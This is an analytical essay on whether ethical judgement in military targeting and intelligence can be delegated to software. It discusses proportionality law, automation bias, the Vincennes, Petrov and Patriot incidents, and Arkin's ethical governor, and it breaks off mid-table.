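# Whether ethical judgement can be delegated to automated systems in military and intelligence decisions

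## What it means to hand an ethical decision to a machine

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to find targets, score people as possible threats and advise commanders. Most of this work concerns facts, such as what is in a building, who carries a certain phone or how far a blast would reach. Ethical judgement, by contrast, means deciding what someone ought to do when values conflict or when a rule does not settle the case. Some researchers and former officials think machines could take over part of this judgement too, and might do it better than frightened or exhausted people.

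Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a decision without a person independently weighing the case. A government can choose this openly by fielding a weapon that picks its own targets. It can also develop through habit, when officers still sign for every strike but no longer weigh each case themselves. Governments want faster decisions and someone who remains answerable for them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 presidential memorandum, lists faster adoption of AI alongside "clear lines of accountability" in the chain of command.

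### The rules that govern a strike

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. They are a compromise between humanity and military necessity. Military necessity allows a force to take the measures it needs to defeat its enemy, provided the law does not forbid them. A commander cannot use it to justify breaking the other rules, because the states that drafted those rules had already taken it into account.

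Under the most basic rule, distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building or a bridge counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time, so its status can change from one week to the next. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are.

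An attacker must also take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and to warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

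Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but the attacker expects to harm civilians. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol prohibits an attack if its foreseeable side effects, counting civilian deaths and injuries as well as damaged property, are "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could reasonably foresee, so a strike may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed several civilians. Article 57 applies the same test to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must refrain from launching such an attack and must cancel or suspend one if the excess becomes apparent.

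Some of the states that matter most here are not parties to the treaty. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States has signed without ratifying and Israel has not joined. This matters less because states are also bound by customary law. In the Red Cross study of that law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck concluded from state practice that proportionality binds all sides in every armed conflict.

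### One strike, taken apart

Suppose a brigade headquarters learns at four in the morning that a truck-mounted rocket launcher is parked in a shed behind a bakery. The launcher fired on a nearby town the evening before. Three bakers have just started work. Deciding whether to strike involves at least five separate tasks.

| Task | In this case | What software could do | What a person would still do |
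|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Is the launcher in the shed, and who is nearby? | Compare drone video with radar and phone data; model the blast of each available bomb | Ask what the data leave out, such as a family asleep above the shop |
| Applying a fixed rule | Is the site on the no-strike list? Does the expected death toll require a general's approval? | Check both at once, then block the strike or send it upward | Notice when the rule fits the case badly |
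| Weighing values | Would the bakers' deaths be excessive, set against stopping the launcher? | Calculate an answer from weights that people supplied, or from patterns in past decisions | Judge this case on its own facts |
| Choosing the rule or the weights in advance | Why does approval move to a general at five expected deaths, and not at two? | Show how many past strikes each limit would have stopped | Set the limit and defend it |
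| Deciding whether to act at all | Strike now, wait for the bakers to leave, send a patrol, or do nothing? | Rank the options against a stated goal | Decide whether the goal is worth pursuing tonight |

Software is well suited to establishing facts and applying fixed rules, but even these tasks involve value judgements. For example, someone has to choose the confidence level at which a system reports a launcher, and a threshold of 80 per cent will expose more civilians to mistaken strikes than one of 95 per cent.

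Most of the dispute is about weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If headquarters has already decided that destroying a launcher justifies up to five civilian deaths, software can approve the strike instantly, without the duty officer weighing anything. The people who set the limit did the weighing months earlier, in an office, without knowing what would be near this launcher. There is a case for deciding in advance, since they had time and lawyers and were not under fire. But the right weight depends on circumstances. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, gives the example of a water treatment plant: damage to it matters more if earlier attacks have already crippled the supply. A fixed limit doesn't account for this unless the people who set it anticipated it.

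Forces already set such limits, with or without computers. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), some military manuals even offer maximum ratios of civilian deaths to military gain. Rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its members may use force, are often stricter than the law. Gillard cites a 2010 order to NATO-led troops in Afghanistan that required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving a strike. A strict order like this is in one respect easier to automate than the law, because it requires commanders to settle a question of fact, however hard to answer, rather than judge whether the harm would be excessive.

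The law also barely covers the last task in the table. It permits some strikes and forbids others, but seldom requires one. An attack on the shed could satisfy every rule and still be a mistake, for instance if ceasefire talks open at noon.

### Why proportionality has no unit of measurement

To apply the proportionality rule by calculation, a programmer would need an exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage, and nobody has one. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, described the comparison as one "between unlike quantities and values". It listed questions that remain open after a commander accepts the principle: how much weight to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to include in each total, what period and area to consider, and how much danger commanders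 must accept for their own troops in order to spare civilians. At the bakery, deciding what to include might mean deciding whether to count the households that will go without bread. The committee expected human rights lawyers and experienced combat commanders to assign different weights, and doubted that commanders from different military traditions would always agree in close cases.

Its remedy was the standard of the "reasonable military commander", which helps in extreme cases. Bombing a refugee camp because its inhabitants knit socks for soldiers is plainly unlawful, while bombing an ammunition dump is not unlawful merely because a farmer is ploughing nearby. The standard gives no guidance on the cases in between. Gillard found that neither the Protocol nor the military manuals explain how to interpret "excessive", though she regards the standard as broad but still meaningful, and points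 out that commanders make the comparison all the time.

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree on how much civilian harm is legitimate in war. They presented two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or morality of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Neither the academics nor the officers agreed among themselves, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The study covered only two scenarios, and answers to a questionnaire may differ from orders given under fire, but people who disagree when answering a questionnaire seem unlikely to agree under the pressure of war.

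A machine would at least treat like cases alike, which the experts did not. But somebody would have to choose its weights, and the study gives no reason to think that any one group's weights are correct. One response, from Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute, is that the law should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation after it, rather than on finding the right number. Numbers may also mislead the people who read them. A screen that shows "expected civilian deaths: 3, limit: 5" looks like a statement of fact, although the limit is a moral choice. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, published in December 2025, traces "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to present-day AI.

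### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by their position relative to a "loop" that runs from spotting a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, and the weapon does not fire if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, a person sets limits, watches and can intervene, but the weapon fires if the person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, a person activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further human action. Autonomous weapons are usually defined by this last arrangement.

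American policy uses these categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and hardly at all on the technology's sophistication. A crude device can therefore be more autonomous than a very advanced one that needs an operator's command to fire. The same machine can often run in more than one mode.

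People use these terms more loosely outside the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says that officials and commentators routinely confuse the categories. A possible example is a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Since the directive defines one class of weapon as acting without any further human step once switched on, "in the loop" must mean something weaker in that statement, perhaps only that a person switched the weapon on.

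### When advice becomes delegation

A decision-support system proposes, ranks or checks options while a person formally decides. Because the system doesn't attack anything itself, it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) notes that these systems have received little attention compared with autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two and finds that both shape what people do in decisions to use force, though often at different phases of the targeting process.

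In the bakery example, the duty officer sees a map with the shed marked in red, a confidence score, an estimate of civilian deaths within the permitted limit, and a button marked "approve". Twenty other proposals are waiting. If she presses the button without looking at the video or asking about the bakers, she has in effect left the decision to the system, yet the strike still counts as one with a human in the loop. Nobody has ordered her to defer, but she is short of time and may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even with more diligence, she could reject what the system proposes but could not consider options it never showed her.

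Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, reports that some American units in Iraq used software to choose the safest route for convoys, based on records of past attacks. One road had been so dangerous that convoys stopped using it. With no convoys there were no new attacks to record, so over time the road came to look safe. The software recommended it, a convoy took it, and American soldiers died in an attack. The software's mistaken estimate of risk had stood in for a decision about which lives to put in danger, even though the software had no weapon and nobody had asked it a moral question.

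Cases like this have led some analysts to want a wider definition of a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that the lethal decision increasingly lies in the software that assigns targets, and that software able to select and engage targets without an operator should count as an autonomous weapon whether or not it sits inside a drone. They wrote while the Pentagon was under orders to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Their definition would cover a targeting program that runs by itself, but not the system on the duty officer's screen, because she still presses the button. Advocates of "meaningful human control" try to cover her case too, by requiring that people keep enough understanding and influence for the use of force to remain their own act.

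Relying on software is not always delegation. Commanders have always acted on maps they did not draw and reports they could not check. A decision is delegated when nobody with the authority to refuse still weighs the case. Whether somebody does depends as much on time, training and what the screen shows as on the technology. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues on similar grounds against asking whether military AI in general is acceptable. It treats intelligence processing, target recommendation and autonomous weapons separately because each raises its own problems.

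### How intelligence decisions differ

Intelligence agencies decide whom to watch, whom to name as a threat and what to tell a leader, but rarely whether to fire. The conflict of values is as real in these decisions as in decisions to fire, and privacy and security have no common unit either. Surveillance law uses the same word, proportionality, for weighing an intrusion against the need for it. Gillard also draws this parallel, noting that the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only where the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society, for reasons that include national security.

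Mistakes in surveillance are harder to discover than mistakes in bombing, which leave rubble and witnesses. People whom an agency watches without good reason usually never find out, so nobody complains and the agency may never learn that its system was wrong. Naming someone as a threat carries a different risk. An analyst may understand a score as a reason to look more closely, but the border officer or targeting cell that receives it next may treat it as an established fact.

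Advising a leader involves a less obvious kind of judgement. Whoever writes the briefing chooses which doubts to include and how alarming to make the first sentence, and a president who reads "attack likely" may mobilise an army. Software that drafts the briefing takes over some of those choices, even if every fact it includes is correct.

### Three questions for any case

Claims that "the AI decided" usually treat several of these things as one, so it helps to ask first exactly what people handed over. Locating the launcher is a different job from judging the bakers' deaths acceptable, and evidence that software does the first well is poor evidence about how well it does the second.

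Whether a system's result deserves trust depends partly on its error rate, ideally compared with that of people working under the same pressure. French, in *War and Technology*, points out that the kind of error matters as well as the number. It would be wrong to use a medical system that made fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimated the survival chances of one race or sex. When a decision involves weighing values, there is often no agreed right answer to count errors against, so trust has to rest on something else, such as the reasons a person can give and whether others can challenge them.

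The final question is who answered for the decision. The Pentagon's formal position, in the statement that NOTUS published, is that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command and never "within the software itself". Under that position there is somebody to blame, but the blame may be unfair if the officer had no means of knowing that the system was wrong. Philosophers call the case where no person can fairly be held responsible a responsibility gap. Knowing who is formally responsible also doesn't establish whether anyone was in fact held to account after a particular strike.

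## Human judgement under pressure in the Vincennes, Petrov and Patriot cases

Three incidents show in unusual detail how well people judge under pressure, which is the standard any machine has to be compared with. In each, a military computer system reported an approaching aircraft or missile, and people had between about one and fifteen minutes to respond. They mainly had to work out what was true, but they were rarely certain, so they also had to decide whose lives to risk if they were wrong.

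### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers that could track many aircraft at once. During the battle, a scheduled Iran Air flight to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot down the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

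Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The sequence below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What people reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | The crew begin tracking it |
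| 06:50 | Only the type of transponder code that airliners use; about 6,000 feet and climbing | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and another labels the aircraft "F-14" on a large display |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
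| 06:52 | Above 9,000 feet and climbing | The aircraft has not answered repeated radio warnings; it reaches 20 miles and the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet and climbing, at under 400 knots | A petty officer reports over the internal circuit that it is descending |
| 06:54 | Almost 13,000 feet and climbing | The captain fires two missiles; several of the crew later remember an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

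The crew made two separate errors. The first concerned the military code. The operator's device did not follow a moving target automatically, and he had left it set to the area around the airport, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The second error, misreporting the altitude, is harder to explain because the petty officer's own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him, but he passed on the false reports without looking and later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

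The software may have added to the confusion. The airliner's track number in the system changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight. About two minutes before the shot, an operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, since the other aircraft's altitude does not match what they remembered.

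French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, present the Vincennes as a case of automation bias, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner and nobody in the command crew disagreed. The official record contradicts them on both points. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, its data on the airliner were accurate, and one officer raised the possibility that it was an airliner. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

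That conclusion warrants caution because the Department of Defense was judging its own ship and a system it had only recently taken into battle. Even if the system worked as designed, the design may have been at fault. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing them. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Vincennes incident as one of several accidents to which flawed software development contributed. Another was the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which the Navy blamed on the crew before later investigations pointed to the navigation software.

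Better information might have saved the airliner, but the decision also rested on a value judgement. Crowe noted that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Whoever chose that default decided that, in case of doubt, the people in the aircraft should bear the risk rather than the people on the ship. That default is in tension with the legal rule that an attacker must presume a person of doubtful status to be a civilian. The reason for it was that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark the year before, and revised rules of engagement then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at.

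Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes accepted some risk to spare a possible civilian aircraft by letting it come about ten miles closer than he had said he would. The commanding officer of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

The investigation found no negligent or culpable conduct, and nobody was punished. The regional commander sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended dropping it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The tapes did at least correct the public record. Without them, the crew's false memory might have remained the official version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus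 Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts the findings with Crowe's first account, in which the plane had been diving and outside its air corridor.

### Petrov and the false missile alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations with the United States were very bad. Earlier that month Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner they mistook for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board.

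Petrov's instructions were to base his assessment on the computer readouts and inform his superiors. Thirty years later he described his doubts for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. The alert also seemed suspiciously strong because it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks. According to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, he also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, and after 23 minutes no missiles had landed.

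The likely cause was sunlight, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana briefly lined up so that high clouds may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which could have registered the glare as rocket exhaust.

Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. The data therefore didn't settle what he should report, and he had to choose which mistake to risk. He preferred delaying a true warning to endorsing a false one that might lead to a nuclear launch.

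The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated. Several levels of command stood between him and any launch order, and Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically. Chatham House says that Soviet forces are believed to have planned to launch under attack, not on a warning alone. Other officers would probably have had a chance to catch the error. Still, Petrov did not know how they would respond, and he was brave and correct to call the alarm false.

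It's unclear how representative Petrov's success is of human judgement in general. He was covering for a sick colleague that night. He had a civilian education and believed that the professional soldiers on his team would have passed the alarm on. Some of what he knew could have gone into the software, such as a rule that an attack by five missiles is implausible, although an enemy who learned of that rule could exploit it. His sense of how far to trust this particular system would have been harder to write down in advance.

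The Soviet military reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in his logbook and did not reward him. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the equipment had entered service too early.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a highly automated American air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming aircraft and missiles. In the first days of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, one battery's computer classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that the soldiers thought the missile was heading for their outpost, followed the computer's recommendation and fired. The object was a British Tornado jet, and both crew members died. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot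 down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reports 11 Patriot launches in that campaign, two of which brought down allied aircraft. Eleven launches are too few to calculate a reliable error rate, but allied pilots were alarmed enough to change how they flew near the batteries.

French and Lindsay cite the writer Peter Singer's view that the soldiers could veto the computer but were unwilling to overrule a machine they considered quicker and better. This fits the idea of automation bias, but the crews may also have had little other information. According to a blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, the battery that hit the Tornado lacked full communications and had about sixty seconds to decide. Vetoing the computer would have meant risking their lives on a hunch. The Tornado's identification equipment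 had also failed, and according to The National Interest's *Fact*, the British ultimately blamed that failure for the deaths.

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for 35 years, describes the causes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as a complex mix of human and machine failures. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system", even when the manual leaves the decision to the crew. The Patriot soldiers were formally in the loop, as was the duty officer in the bakery example.

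The Vincennes crew overrode correct data, Petrov rightly doubted wrong data, and the Patriot crews deferred to wrong data. A rule that crews must always trust the machine would have protected Flight 655 but done harm in the other two incidents. Always trusting the crew instead would have helped only if they had an independent reason for their view. Petrov could ask the radar operators and knew the satellites were unreliable. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles, but the people deciding whether to fire did not look at it. The Patriot crews seem to have had neither the time nor the information to check what the system told them.

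We can't estimate from these three cases how often people get such decisions right. They are famous because two ended in deaths and the other could have. Investigators don't write reports about the many times an operator correctly ignored a glitch or believed a warning.

### What soldiers reported about their own conduct

Besides misreading situations, people in war sometimes knowingly break the rules. In 2011 a Royal Marine sergeant, Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. In 2020 an official Australian inquiry found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan, though it stressed that the vast majority of special forces soldiers had behaved honourably.

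Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, cites a US Army survey as evidence that such failures extend beyond a few criminals. In 2006, the Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

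I think the figures on reporting are the most worrying for anyone who relies on human control, because armies learn of most abuse only if somebody in the unit reports it.

An anonymous questionnaire is a reasonable way to learn what soldiers think and what they will admit, but it can't establish what happened. Some respondents will have hidden things they did, so the true rate of mistreatment would be higher than reported, though a few may have boasted. A soldier who did not agree that he would report a killing may have been undecided, and people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. The survey also found that soldiers with high levels of anger or heavy combat exposure were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants. This fits Arkin's view that emotion drives abuse, but anger could also be a result of the same events, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish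 between these explanations.

The survey's main limitation is that it did not compare soldiers with machines. It shows that the human standard is lower than armies would like, but better leadership or shorter tours might raise it, and the survey does not show whether software would. One early result is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first uses of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, however.

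### A Ranger platoon's mistake

Soldiers can also do their best and still shoot the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

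He thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he objects to letting the machine make the decision itself, at least in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, computers match patterns and cannot judge intent, and more data will not fix this.

The incident supports the first part of this lesson better than the second. Ramos had several sources that agreed with one another and were all wrong, and cross-checking software might well help with that problem. The incident is weak evidence on whether a machine could ever judge intent, since his own judgement of it failed that day. Ramos also allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as structured airspace, but the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns both happened in the air, and in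 both the difficulty was telling a harmless aircraft from a dangerous one. His account is strongest on responsibility. He could say immediately whose decision it had been, and he had known enough about the situation for that answer to be meaningful.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

In experiments, researchers can control what a machine gets wrong and observe how people respond to its advice. French and Lindsay describe a study from the 1990s in which Linda Skitka and colleagues put people in a flight simulator. Some had an automated aid and others had only the ordinary instruments. The researchers told participants that the instruments were completely accurate and the aid was not. People with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97 per cent. In a small NASA study from 1992, an automatic checklist advised crews to shut down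 the less damaged of two engines. Three quarters of them did so, against a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist.

These are failures of attention more than of moral judgement, but they affect moral judgement too, because a person who stops looking at the instruments will not notice the fact that should have changed the decision.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military task on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds in armed forces,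 a brief introduction to a new system could make officers worse at checking it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared holding either a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried text labels imitating "vision AI", software that identifies objects on a screen, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no difference in the first round, which had 54 trainees, so the researchers blurred the footage and repeated the test with 27 others.

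The labels again had no significant effect. With clear footage, the share of correct decisions differed by less than three percentage points whether the labels were correct, incorrect or missing. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. In the blurred round, trainees said in 45 per cent of their responses to wrong labels that the label had affected the decision for the worse, but the researchers could not detect this in the decisions.

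This is some evidence, though not very strong, that automation bias is not inevitable. The samples were small, particularly in the second round. The trainees had time to look, were not tired, and could see the person for themselves, whereas a Patriot crew sees only what the system displays.

The more troubling result is that human judgement, the standard for comparison, was poor when the object was an unusually shaped camera. In the researchers' model, with clear footage and a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent when a person in military clothing held a rifle and 32 per cent when the same person held the camera. With blurred footage, the figure for the camera fell to about 20 per cent. Most trainees would therefore have shot someone carrying a camera, and they were usually confident even when they were wrong.

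Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing, because they chose correctly 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire. That figure cannot be right if most of them shot the person with the camera. It makes more sense as the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, which would mean the trainees were too quick to shoot. People also bring prejudices to such decisions. French and Lindsay cite a video-game experiment by Joshua Correll in which participants under time pressure were more likely to mistake an unarmed man for an armed one if he was Black than if he was white. Black participants did this about as much as white ones.

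A recent incident suggests how the laboratory findings might apply in practice. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or who caught the mistake, so ordinary carelessness remains possible.

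### Whether officers would lose the skill

Even a reliable system might do harm in the long run if officers become worse at moral decisions because they no longer make them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling". French and Lindsay develop the argument from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. On this view, an officer learns to notice and act on what matters in hard cases by facing many of them. Someone who has spent years approving a machine's proposals will lack that practice when the machine fails or a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. She will also be less confident about challenging the machine, so automation bias and deskilling could reinforce each other.

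Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, add that this could happen even if the system's recommendations are better than the officer's own, because the harm comes from the habit of accepting them without reflection. They also consider it imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools. They recommend training officers against over-reliance and using AI in ways that make them deliberate more.

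The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza as an example of faster targeting, and explicitly decline to say whether the commanders involved lost any moral skill. The simulator studies show that people check less while an aid is running, which is different from a lasting loss of ability. The Australian experiment measured single decisions within one short session. A proper test would give unfamiliar dilemmas, without any software, to officers who had worked with a decision-support system for a year or more and to officers who had not. It would also need an agreed way to score the answers, which is difficult for the same reason that proportionality is.

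It is also unclear how much skill there is to lose. Aristotle's point about habit applies to bad habits too, and the soldiers in the MHAT IV survey had plenty of practice making decisions about civilians. Practice probably improves judgement only when someone reviews the decisions afterwards and the officer learns which ones were wrong.

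## Arkin's ethical governor and the laws of war as software

Ronald Arkin thought that weapons with the laws of war built into them might follow those laws better than soldiers under stress do. In 2006 he asked the US Army Research Office to fund a survey of opinion on lethal robots, a software design that would keep such robots within the law, and a working prototype. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier defence grants. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the design of an "ethical governor", which remains the most fully specified attempt to turn military ethics into code.

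In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin explained why he expects robots to behave better than soldiers. A robot has no anger or fear, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire when an identification is doubtful. It could combine data from more sources than a person can follow, and engineers could design it to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" suspected in the Vincennes shootdown. It could also report abuses by the soldiers around it, which only about half of the troops in the Army's 2006 survey said they would do. These are claims about what engineers might achieve, and a machine without emotions can still misidentify a target, as the Patriot system did when it classified a British jet as a missile.

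### How the governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that fires the weapons. It can block an attack, or change the weapon and the point of release, but it never starts an attack.

Each rule in the ethical governor is a short record containing a logical formula, a plain-language explanation, the rule's source and a switch that turns it on or off. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, becomes true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. The rules of engagement for each mission go into short-term memory.

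When the robot proposes to fire, the software follows these steps:

1. **Turn the evidence into statements.** Sensor readings, maps and intelligence become statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where commanders have authorised attacks. An identification counts only if its certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. **Check the prohibitions.** If even one is true, block the shot, report the reason and plan again. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, reclassify it as a non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner.
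3. **Look for an obligation.** Continue only if at least one rule requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise hold fire.
4. **Search for the least harmful shot.** Take the weapon most likely to destroy the target and try every release point from which it would work. Discard any point that breaks a prohibition, estimate the "carnage" at the others and keep the lowest figure.
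5. **Compare the result with a limit.** If the carnage is acceptable given the target's importance, fire. If it is too high, or if every release point breaks a prohibition, repeat step 4 with a less effective weapon. If no weapons remain, hold fire.

The robot may go on to step 4 only if (P1 or P2 or P3 …) is false and (O1 or O2 or O3 …) is true, where each P is a prohibition and each O an obligation. If even one prohibition is true, the robot may not proceed, however many obligations are true.

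The third step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has ordered. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that explicit orders make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards. The step also means that people decide in advance, and in general terms, whether to act at all. In the bakery example, a commander who had written "rocket launchers must be engaged" would have made that decision before anyone knew about the bakery.

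Most of the difficult ethics is in the last two steps. "Carnage" combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, so somebody must decide how much each counts. The limit on carnage comes from a table. "Military necessity" here means the target's priority on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
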